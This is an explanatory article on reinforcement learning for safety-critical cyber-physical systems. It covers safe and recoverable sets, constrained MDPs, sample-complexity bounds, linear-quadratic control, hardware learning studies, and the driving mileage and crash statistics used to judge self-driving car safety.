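# Reinforcement learning for safety-critical cyber-physical systems: limited data, limits on exploration, and guarantees

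## What is a learning controller, and what can be guaranteed about it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Engineers want to use it to control machinery whose behaviour is hard to write down as equations. Unlike in a video game, a failed trial in a car, a metal printer or a power grid can injure people or wreck equipment. It therefore matters how few trials a controller that learns this way needs, and what engineers can prove about its behaviour during and after learning.

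### The control loop and how a controller learns

Cars, printers and grids are cyber-physical systems, which are physical processes that software controls through sensors and actuators. The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), from the US standards institute NIST, describes their central loop, in which the system measures its surroundings, calculates, and acts, typically changing the properties it measured. Timing also matters, because an otherwise correct steering command is wrong if it arrives late.

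Control engineers call the physical process being controlled the plant. At each step $k$, the plant has a state $x_k$, the controller applies an action $u_k$, and the plant is subject to a disturbance $w_k$, which the controller neither chooses nor knows in advance. The dynamics $f$ determine the next state, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$. In lane keeping, the state is the car's sideways position, its angle to the lane and its speed. The action is a steering command, and a gust of wind is a disturbance. The policy maps what the controller observes to an action. In a learning controller, the policy is often a neural network, with parameters learned from data. The reward is the score for each step. Lane-keeping studies almost always base it on the distance from the centre line, according to the *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020).

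Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, ran the whole scheme on a real car, a two-seat electric Renault. The policy took in one forward camera image, the speed and the steering angle, and output a steering command and a target speed. The reward was forward speed, and a trial ended when the safety driver took over, so the total reward was roughly the distance driven without help. For exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them, the researchers added random noise to the policy's output. Larger swings covered more situations but were harder for the safety driver to anticipate. The best version drove a 250-metre stretch of private road without intervention after 11 training trials, which took about 15 minutes. The test was mild, because trials ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h, the team had tuned the learning algorithm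 in a simulator beforehand, and a person sat ready to grab the wheel.

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task like this as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends, with some randomness, only on the present state and action. The aim is a policy $\pi$ that earns the most reward on average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r(x_k,u_k)\Big]$$

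Here $r$ is the reward, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything random when the controller follows $\pi$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Kendall and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.9$, at which a reward fifty steps ahead counts for about half a per cent of an immediate one. The formula has no separate term for harm, so a crash counts only through the reward lost or any penalty the designer included.

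Kendall and colleagues' method was model-free, meaning that it adjusted the policy directly from experience without building a model of the dynamics. Model-based learning fits such a model, sometimes a physical model plus a learned correction, and uses it to plan or to generate practice data. It typically needs fewer real trials, but the policy can only be as good as the model. A model also helps with safety, because an engineer can use it to calculate where an action might lead before the plant takes it. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates what each family of methods can guarantee. Its entry for model-free learning is "none intrinsic". For model-based learning it lists several routes to safety, all of them additions to the basic algorithm.

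A learned model is least reliable where data are sparse. This kind of uncertainty, which more data would reduce, is called epistemic uncertainty. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the next state for any state and action, with an error bar that widens away from the data. The width of the error bar depends on prior assumptions about how quickly the dynamics can vary, and wrong assumptions can make it too narrow.

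### Safe now, and safe for ever

"Safe" has several meanings in this literature. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues) lists five definitions, including never reaching a state that people have labelled unsafe and being able to return to any state already visited. The first is the useful one for machinery. It means that the plant never leaves the safe set, the states in which no harm is occurring. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives the lane as an example of a safe set for a self-driving car.

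Being in the safe set at this moment does not settle the matter. A car just inside the line and heading outwards at speed is still in its lane, but no steering that the tyres can deliver may bring it round in time. A plant whose state is a single number shows the same thing exactly:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k + w_k, \qquad |u_k| \le 0.25, \quad |w_k| \le 0.1, \quad \text{safe set } |x| \le 1$$

Without control, this plant moves 20% further from zero at every step, like a pole tipping over. The control input can push it back, but its size is limited.

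Suppose the controller can hold the state between $-c$ and $c$ forever. The hardest case is at the edge, $x = c$, when the control pushes inwards and the disturbance pushes outwards, both at full strength. The next state is then $1.2c - 0.25 + 0.1$, which must not exceed $c$, so $0.2c \le 0.15$ and the largest possible $c$ is 0.75. The states with $|x| \le 0.75$ form the recoverable set, from which some available control can keep the plant in the safe set forever. Control theorists call this a robust control invariant set. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (2025) defines it as a set in which every state has a permitted control that keeps the next state in the set under every permitted disturbance.

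If the plant is between 0.75 and 1, it is safe now, but disturbances can drive it out of the safe set whatever the controller does. From 0.8, full control against the worst disturbance gives 0.81 at the next step. The excess over 0.75, initially 0.05, grows by 20% each step if the worst disturbance continues, and the plant leaves the safe set at the ninth step. From 0.95, it leaves at the second. Under full control, the plant leaves only if the disturbances are unfavorable, since with no disturbance it moves from 0.8 back to 0.71.

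The 0.75 can also be found by a step-by-step calculation that shows when no recoverable set exists. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) finds the states that a controller can keep within bounds for one step under any disturbance, then for two steps, then three, and so on. These sets can only shrink, and their limit, if it is not empty, is the recoverable set that contains all the others. For the small plant, the edge moves from 1 to 0.958, 0.924, 0.895 and on towards 0.75. If the disturbance bound rises from 0.1 to 0.21, no recoverable set exists, even though the control bound of 0.25 is still larger. The controller must act before the disturbance arrives, so it cannot guarantee keeping the plant closer to zero than 0.21, but the calculation at the edge allows a $c$ of at most 0.2.

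### Settling, and surviving a wrong model

Stability, unlike safety, means that the plant settles at or near a chosen state. The usual proof relies on a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state whose steady decrease shows that the plant is coming to rest. A car that swings over the line and then returns to the centre of its lane is stable but not safe. A plant can also be safe but not stable. If a controller always pushes the small plant towards zero at full strength, the plant stays safe from any start within 0.75 of zero but never comes to rest. Even with no disturbance, it jumps from 0.1 to −0.13, then to 0.094, and so on.

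A gentler rule, $u = -0.7x$ with the push capped at 0.25, does settle. Near zero it turns the dynamics into $x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + w_k$, so without disturbances the state halves at every step. With them it cannot stay at zero, but for starts near zero it obeys

$$|x_k| \le 0.5^k\,|x_0| + 2\max|w|$$

The first term is the effect of the plant's initial state, which decays over time. The second is the lasting effect of the disturbance, here a band of 0.2 around zero. Schoellig and colleagues describe the general form of this bound, input-to-state stability, as a common notion of stability under disturbances. When the disturbance is random and its size is known only statistically, the corresponding results bound the average distance from the target instead.

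Robustness means that stability or safety holds even when the model is wrong. Some error is certain. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) expect slight differences between training and deployment in any cyber-physical system, from causes such as signal noise, production tolerances and recalibration. Small errors can matter a lot. Suppose the engineer's model uses a factor of 1.2, but the true factor could be anything from 1.1 to 1.3. The edge calculation with 1.3 gives a $c$ of 0.5, so a state of 0.6 may be unrecoverable even though it is comfortably recoverable according to the model.

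A standard remedy is to treat the model's error as part of the disturbance. In the small plant the error is at most $0.1|x|$, so it is at most 0.1 anywhere in the safe set. Adding it to the existing disturbance gives a bound of 0.2, which shrinks the recoverable set to $|x| \le 0.25$. This guarantee is sound, but it excludes half of the range that the plant could in fact use. Brunke and colleagues criticize robust control in general for the same reason, since planning for the worst case usually reduces performance. They think learning can help because data can show that the error is smaller than the engineer had to assume.

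### How strong a guarantee is, and when it begins

The weakest of the common guarantees holds only on average. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a decision problem in which the controller maximises reward while expected accumulated cost stays under a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r(x_k,u_k)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} c(x_k,u_k)\Big] \le d$$

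Let the cost $c$ be 1 for every step outside the safe set and 0 otherwise, and set $d$ to 1. A policy that leaves the safe set for one step in every run meets the limit. So does a policy that stays safe in 99 runs out of 100 and spends 100 steps outside the safe set in the other. The constraint does not distinguish between these policies, although most people would not regard them as equally safe.

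A guarantee with high probability, as formulated in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026), requires the state to stay in the safe set over the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$. The paper points out that a CMDP constraint on a suitable cost can imply this requirement but is not equivalent to it. With the counting cost, any unsafe run costs at least 1, so an average cost of no more than 0.01 ensures safety in at least 99% of runs. But that limit also rejects the policy with one disastrous run in a hundred, which meets the 99% requirement.

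Brunke and colleagues define their probabilistic level of safety separately for each time step, which is a weaker guarantee than safety over the whole run. If a controller is safe with probability 99.9% at each step and failures are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps (100 seconds of driving at ten actions a second) without a failure.

A worst-case guarantee holds for every disturbance within the stated bound. The recoverable set of 0.75 provides such a guarantee, but none is possible from 0.8. If the disturbance is random and spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, full control from 0.8 returns the plant to the recoverable set at the next step with probability 70%, and an escape takes at least nine steps and a long run of disturbances near the upper limit. A strong probabilistic guarantee is therefore available at a state where a worst-case one is not. A worst-case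 guarantee can also fail if a disturbance exceeds the assumed bound. For example, a single disturbance of 0.15 can carry the plant from 0.75 to 0.8.

All of these guarantees can apply to the finished policy alone or to every trial that produced it. Guaranteeing only the finished policy may be enough if it learns in a simulator, but not if it learns on the plant, and Brunke and colleagues treat safety during learning as a separate requirement. According to Mestres and colleagues, standard reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee safety either during or after learning, and CMDP algorithms generally don't guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning.

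Their own algorithm comes closer. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later one violates the constraint by no more than a small margin, made up of the bias in the algorithm's estimates and a sampling error. Halving the tolerance for sampling error takes about four times as many trial runs per update, and the stated confidence falls with each update. The guarantee also applies to policies rather than individual runs, so if the constraint permits a collision in 1% of runs, a policy that meets it may still collide during training. In the experiments on a humanoid robot and a small drone, the researchers trained the policies in simulation and ran them on the hardware without further training. They acknowledge that the implementation did not meet some of the theorem's assumptions.

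Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a model-based alternative in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their controller must satisfy the constraints under every model in a set of sampled dynamics models. They prove that, under regularity conditions on the dynamics, the system stays safe throughout learning with high probability, and they tested the method in simulation and on robot hardware.

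Such conditions seem hard to avoid. Without any information about the factor 1.2 in the small plant, a controller could find the limit of 0.75 only by exceeding it. If it is given in advance that the factor lies between 1.1 and 1.3, it can move freely within 0.5, and its measurements there can narrow the range of possible factors and let it go further out.

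## How much experience does reinforcement learning need?

The sample complexity of a learning method is the amount of experience it needs to reach a stated quality of control. Researchers count it in steps, episodes (runs of a fixed length) or hours on the machine. It ranges from minutes to millions of years, depending mostly on what the method can assume about the plant.

### Why trial and error uses so much data

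Rewards often arrive long after the actions that led to them. Suppose a task gives a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions. A learner that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Every failed attempt gets the same reward of zero, so the learner can't tell from its failures which choices were right.

The number of states also grows quickly with the number of measured quantities. Six quantities with ten levels each make a million states, and a seventh makes ten million. Learners may also miss rare events. If an accident happens once in 100,000 trips, a learner will probably not meet one in its first 10,000. It takes about 300,000 accident-free trips to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 100,000. This is one reason developers use simulators, where one driving policy practised over 1.6 billion km.

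On-policy methods, such as the widely used PPO, learn only from actions that the current policy chose, so they discard old data when the policy changes. Off-policy methods, such as SAC (soft actor-critic), store past steps and train on them repeatedly. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that these methods may misjudge actions that the stored data do not cover. *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation* (2025) ran SAC for 40 million steps and PPO for 160 million on simulated robot tasks, while a model-based method converged within 4 million.

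PPO can still finish training before other algorithms in a simulator. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that PPO needed more steps than the other algorithms but collected them faster by running many copies of the simulation at once. An engineer training on a single real excavator can't collect data in parallel this way.

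### The worst case for a finite problem

For problems with finitely many states, theorists know roughly how much data the worst case requires. Let there be $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The learner must find a policy whose average total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and must succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved that for every algorithm that can do this there is some problem on which it needs, on average, a number of episodes of at least the order of

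$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Known algorithms match this up to logarithmic factors, so the formula also describes roughly how much data is enough.

The proof uses a problem that resembles choosing among many slot machines. In each episode the learner chooses how long to wait, moves through a tree of states to one of its end points, and takes one action there. It then moves at random to either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode, or a bad state, which gives no reward. The two states are equally likely except under one combination of moment, end point and action, which makes the good state slightly more likely. There are roughly $H \cdot S \cdot A$ combinations, and each episode tests only one.

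The rest of the formula is the number of tests per combination. The good state gives a total reward of about $H$, so a coin bias of only $\varepsilon/H$ changes the average reward by $\varepsilon$. Telling a coin with bias $b$ from a fair one takes about $1/b^2$ tosses, which here is $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. Multiplying by $HSA$ gives $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$. One factor of $H$ comes from allowing the dynamics to differ from one step of the episode to the next. If they are the same at every step, the bound falls to $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$.

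Now take the plant with six quantities at ten levels each, and give it one control input, also with ten levels. Then $S = 10^6$ and $A = 10$. Let $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, which is 1% of the largest possible reward. Leaving out constants and the logarithm, the bound is

$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100^3 = 10^{13} \text{ episodes}$$

At ten actions a second, each episode lasts ten seconds, so the total experience needed is about three million years. If the dynamics stay the same throughout each episode, the total is still about 30,000 years.

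The bound means that no algorithm can learn every million-state problem quickly, but a particular plant with a million states may need fewer than $10^{13}$ episodes. In the slot-machine problem, testing one combination gives no information about the others, and few physical plants are like that. A car responds to the steering at 50 km/h almost as it does at 51 km/h, so a measurement at one speed is informative about the other. The camera on Kendall and colleagues' car could produce far more than a million different images, yet the car learned to drive its short stretch of road in 11 trials. But a method that needs so much less data must rely on some regularity in the plant, and it may fail where that regularity does not hold, for instance on a patch of ice.

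Regret, unlike sample complexity, measures how badly the learner performs while it learns. It is the total reward lost compared with following the best policy from the start. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), the regret after $T$ steps is at least of order $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$ in the worst case, and several recent algorithms achieve this bound. For these algorithms, the average loss per episode after $K$ episodes ($T = HK$ steps) is of order $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$. It falls to $\varepsilon$ when $K$ is of order $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, which agrees with the sample complexity.

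### What a constraint adds

In a constrained Markov decision process the policy must also keep its expected cost under a limit. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much more data this takes when the learner can gather data only by running episodes. If the final policy may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$, the answer is of order $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the same as with no constraint. If it may not exceed the limit at all, the answer is of order

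$$\frac{S A H^5}{\varepsilon^2 \zeta^2}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the margin, the gap between the limit and the expected cost of the safest possible policy.

The algorithm builds a model of the dynamics by counting how often each action leads to each state. It then assigns a weight to cost and looks for the policy that maximizes reward minus weighted cost. It raises the weight if the predicted cost is over the limit and lowers it otherwise. To encourage exploration, it treats rarely tried actions as having higher reward and lower cost than estimated from the data.

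The margin matters because cost estimates contain errors. To be sure of meeting the limit, the algorithm has to aim below it by $\Delta$, which reduces reward. One way to lower the expected cost by $\Delta$ is to use the safest policy in a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes and the best permitted policy in the rest. Each episode with the safest policy loses at most $H$ in reward, so the average loss is at most $H\Delta/\zeta$. To keep this loss to about $\varepsilon$, $\Delta$ must be about $\varepsilon\zeta/H$. The cost estimates must then be accurate to $\varepsilon\zeta/H$ instead of $\varepsilon$, and substituting this for $\varepsilon$ in $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ gives the larger bound.

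In the worked example, a margin of 10 raises the requirement from $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ episodes, and a margin of 1 raises it to $10^{17}$. If even the safest policy only just meets the limit, the bound is infinite. Liu and colleagues also show that no algorithm can avoid this growth, because an earlier lower bound of the same order applies even to a learner that can sample any state it chooses.

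"Zero violation" is a narrower guarantee than it may seem. Like any CMDP constraint, it limits only the average cost. The returned policy is also a random mixture of all the policies used during learning, so cautious policies can offset early ones that broke the limit. The guarantee doesn't cover the learning episodes, where safety guarantees usually require further assumptions, such as a policy already known to be safe. The algorithm also needs $\zeta$ as an input, and an engineer working with an unknown plant may not know it.

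### Why linear plants can be cheap to learn

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard control problem with far more structure:

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k, \qquad \text{cost per step } x_k^\top Q x_k + u_k^\top R u_k$$

From here on, $A$ and $B$ are matrices that describe the plant. The cost penalises distance from the target and control effort. If the engineer knows $A$ and $B$, a formula gives the best controller, which has the form $u = Kx$. If not, the learner has to find their $n(n+p)$ entries, where $n$ is the number of states and $p$ the number of inputs. With six states and one input, that is 42 numbers, whereas the finite version of the same plant had ten million state-action pairs.

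Exploration is also easier when the learner knows the plant is linear. In the small unstable plant $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k + w_k$ from the previous section, the factor 1.2 is the same near zero as at the edge of the safe set, so the learner does not have to visit the edge to learn how the plant behaves there.

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, analysed a learner that makes $N$ separate runs with random inputs, fits $A$ and $B$ by least squares, and then designs a controller. Once $N$ is large enough, with probability $1-\delta$ the cost $\hat J$ of that controller exceeds the lowest possible cost $J_\star$ by a fraction of at most the order of

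$$\frac{\hat J - J_\star}{J_\star} \;\lesssim\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{(n+p)\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs. The constant $C$ depends on the plant. It is small if inputs readily move the state in every direction, and large if the plant is hard to control even when the model is known. Plants that are easier to control tend to be harder to identify. Heavily damped plants, for example, are easy to control but hard to identify because inputs barely move them. Unstable plants are easy to identify but hard to control.

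The bound holds for a controller that allows for errors in the fitted model. Dean and colleagues estimate how large those errors could be and look for a controller that stabilises every plant within that range. They tested this in simulation on a slightly unstable plant with three states. Controllers designed as if the fitted model were exact often failed to stabilise the plant, even with plenty of data, while controllers that allowed for error succeeded with few observations.

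A learner that must perform well while it learns faces a different limit. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that the best achievable regret after $T$ steps is of order $\sqrt{p^2 n T}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the number of steps grows a hundredfold, total regret grows about tenfold and average regret per step falls to about a tenth. Researchers had conjectured that regret could grow much more slowly, as $\log T$.

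The small plant shows why it can't. Under the gentle rule $u = -0.7x$ from the previous section, its state follows $x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + w_k$. A plant with a factor of 1.9 and an input twice as strong would behave identically under this rule, because $1.9 - 2 \times 0.7 = 0.5$, although its best controller is different. A learner can distinguish the two plants only by departing from the rule, which worsens performance. Random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the input adds a loss of about $\sigma^2 T$ over $T$ steps, and the remaining model error adds about $1/\sigma^2$. The total loss is smallest when $\sigma^2$ is about $1/\sqrt{T}$, and is then of order $\sqrt{T}$.

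Simple random noise is enough to reach this rate, although it can be a very poor way to explore in finite problems, as the task with 20 correct choices showed. Simchowitz and Foster reach the rate by fitting a model, using the controller that would be best if the model were exact, adding noise, and refitting at intervals that double in length. Treating the fitted model as exact failed in Dean and colleagues' simulation, but Simchowitz and Foster's method starts from a controller that already stabilises the plant. An engineer with an unstable plant needs to obtain such a controller before using the method.

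### When linear plants are expensive

Finding that first controller can itself take an enormous amount of data. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, give a plant with two states as an example:

$$x_{k+1} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \alpha \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} x_k + \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} u_k + w_k$$

The input acts on the second state, which then pushes the first with strength $\alpha$. The controller needs the sign of $\alpha$, since a push in the wrong direction drives the first state away from its target. If $\alpha$ is small, its effect is hard to distinguish from the disturbances. Halving $\alpha$ roughly quadruples the data needed to determine its sign, so no fixed amount is enough for every $\alpha$.

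Long chains make this worse. Suppose a chain has ten states, the input acts only on the first, each state passes half its value to the next, and disturbances hit only the last. The input reaches the last state at about 1/500 of its original strength. Learning how the last state responds to the input then takes roughly 260,000 times as much data as if the input acted on it directly, and each further link quadruples that amount. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that for some classes of plants with fewer inputs than states, the data needed to find a stabilising controller grow exponentially with the number of states.

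The amount of data needed depends on the controllability index, the number of steps before the inputs can influence every state. If the links in the plant have a known minimum strength, the data needed grow at most exponentially with this index. A plant with hundreds of states and an index of 2 or 3 can therefore still be learned from little data. In the ten-state chain, adding an input at every second state cuts the index from ten to two. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) uses the same index to classify plants by how hard it is to identify $A$ and $B$, and also finds both easy and hard classes.

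This is consistent with the $\sqrt{T}$ rate, because that rate is multiplied by a factor that depends on the plant. Tsiamis and colleagues show that this factor can grow exponentially with the number of states, even for chains of integrators, in which each state accumulates the one before it, as position accumulates velocity.

The linearity assumption can also fail. Tyre grip levels off at large steering angles, so a linear model fitted to gentle driving will overestimate how sharply the car can turn in an emergency.

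### Learning with and without a model on real machines

Building a model tends to reduce the amount of data needed, for several reasons. A single step on a plant with six state variables yields six measurements of the dynamics but only one reward. The dynamics do not depend on the policy, so old data stay useful when the policy changes. A model can also serve several tasks, although the survey *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that it must predict well to do so.

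However, a model does not help much in the worst case. Liu and colleagues cite model-free algorithms whose regret on finite problems is also close to the best possible. Most of the saving in data seems to come from regularities in the plant, and a model is a convenient way to exploit them.

*Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (Zheng, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) compared model-based and model-free methods on the same soft silicone arm, which moves when air pressure changes in six chambers. The model-based method chose movements whose results its model predicted with the least certainty. After 100 episodes (20,000 steps, about 6.5 hours), it could reach 20 random targets with an average error of 2 mm. The model-free method, SAC, trained on targets that changed from episode to episode, and its performance on the test targets had not improved after 40,000 steps and 12 hours.

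With a single fixed target, SAC needed only 4,000 steps to do about as well as a model-based method trained for that target, although this was a single run. The large gap appeared when the target varied. The arm's physics stayed the same, but SAC had to relearn how good each action was for each target. SAC also ran with standard settings, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

Other hardware results confirm that model-free learning can be fast. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) cites a four-legged robot that learned to walk forward in 20 minutes without a model. The model-based DayDreamer system took an hour, according to *Physical AI*, but its robot also had to learn to get up off the ground, and nobody reset it between attempts. The same survey reports that SERL, an off-policy system, learned assembly and cable-routing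 tasks in 25 to 50 minutes.

Contact between objects is difficult to model. *WorldSample* (2026) mixed real robot data with data generated by a learned model, which cut physical interaction by 23%. Methods that relied more heavily on the model did much worse at inserting and assembling parts, where the generated data were poor. Huang and Zhou's (2025) paper on data-driven exploration describes another case that favours model-free learning, in which the size of the disturbance depends on the state and the control. Their model-free method had lower regret in simulation than a model-based benchmark, but it works only when the state is a single number, and its proven regret over $N$ rounds of learning grows as $N^{3/4}$, faster than $\sqrt{N}$.

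The heaviest machine in these studies is an 11.5-ton hydraulic excavator. Canales, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision at Speed*, taught a controller to move its arm along set paths, starting with no model, no demonstrations and no simulator. The machine first made random swinging movements for two minutes. Five neural networks learned to predict the arm's motion from these data, and the controller used their predictions to plan 1.2 seconds ahead. After 20 minutes it was about as accurate for its speed as earlier learned controllers that used 100 to 150 minutes of machine data. After 40 minutes its average distance from the path was under a centimetre.

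The earlier controllers also used learned models, so this result shows progress within model-based learning but does not test it against model-free learning. They also ran on a slightly larger excavator. One of them needed only 10 minutes on the machine after training in a simulator, though its error relative to speed was about twice as large. The arm moved only through free air, and Canales and colleagues leave digging and explicit safety constraints to future work. In this study, they capped the controller's commands at half strength in the first episode, raised the cap step by step, and blocked any command that would push a joint past its limit.

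## Why can self-driving cars not learn by trial and error on the road?

Kendall and colleagues' car learned to follow a lane by trial and error, but only on a private road at no more than 10 km/h, with a person ready to take the wheel. In ordinary traffic, the failures that matter most are crashes that injure or kill people. An untrained policy would cause these crashes far too often to be allowed on the road, and a policy good enough to be allowed there would cause them too rarely to learn much from them.

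### How rare the important failures are

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes a benchmark for human drivers on the streets where its cars operate. According to police records, those drivers have 0.21 crashes per million miles that involve a serious injury or death, or about one every 4.8 million miles. A single car driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 22 years to cover that distance.

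A learner also has to find out whether a change improved its policy. Suppose one policy has serious crashes at the human rate and another has 10% fewer. If the first has $N$ crashes over some distance, the second has about $0.9N$, and the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{1.9N}$. To be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, the difference of $0.1N$ must be at least 1.96 standard deviations, so $N$ must be at least about 730. Each policy would have to drive about 3.5 billion miles, and this one comparison would involve nearly 1,400 serious crashes.

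A self-driving car can learn from events that are far more common than crashes. It can receive a penalty for braking hard or passing too close to a cyclist, and in Kendall and colleagues' experiment the trial ended whenever the safety driver took over. But someone has to decide how strongly each kind of event is related to the risk of a crash. A policy can also score better on these measures while becoming more dangerous. For example, it might avoid the penalty for hard braking by braking gently when it needs to stop quickly.

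A single failure can also do a developer serious harm. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes two crashes that reduced public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. In 2018 an Uber development vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. In 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

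Testing a finished policy takes less driving than learning one, but for deaths it still takes an enormous distance. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so $\lambda = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile. A fleet with exactly this rate would complete $n$ miles without a death with probability $(1-\lambda)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-\lambda n}$. For 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is lower, this probability must be no more than 0.05:

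$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} = \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when Kalra and Paddock wrote.

The figure of 275 million miles assumes that nobody dies. By the same reasoning, one death raises the distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Measuring the death rate takes even longer than showing that it is below a limit. The relative error of a count of $x$ events is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$, so an estimate within 20% needs about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common than deaths, and Kalra and Paddock found that a few million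 miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

The calculation also assumes that the policy stays the same. A learning policy changes with every update, so strictly speaking, the miles driven before an update are evidence about the previous policy. An engineer may have good reasons to think that a small update did no harm, but those reasons must come from something other than the earlier mileage.

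### What 271 million driverless miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the car, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's best case. Its crash rates are well below the human benchmark:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
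| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals follow from the number of Waymo crashes in each row, assuming the human benchmark is exact. The first interval is the widest because it is based on only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

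The benefit varies a lot with the type of crash. An earlier peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%. The benefit is smaller for front-to-rear crashes. In the data to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 88 that caused an injury, compared with 169 expected of human drivers.

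Waymo describes several limits of the comparison. The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, in cities with little snow. The benchmark is the average driver, including people who are drunk or distracted. The company adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. Many crashes by human drivers are also never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this only in the row for any reported injury, so the other two rows probably understate the advantage of its cars.

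Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger made a more independent comparison at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. They read the companies' descriptions of each crash from mid-2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this standard over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is a reduction of 68% (interval 60% to 75%). For injury crashes, the reduction was 81% (interval 68% to 89%). For all the crashes counted, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.

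This method also has weaknesses, since the judgement about each crash is subjective and the mileage still came from Waymo. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which reduces injuries without any improvement in driving. Even so, the flaws of either method seem unlikely to explain reductions this large, especially since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo doesn't report them separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At least two fatal crashes involving its cars appear to fall within the 271.3 million miles. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 98 mph hit vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, according to a law firm's page, *Waymo Crash Data*. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a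 Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's account of that collision, and Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) adds that the impact threw the motorcyclist into the path of another car. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a third death, after the period covered by the data, in which a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. By these accounts, another vehicle started all three collisions.

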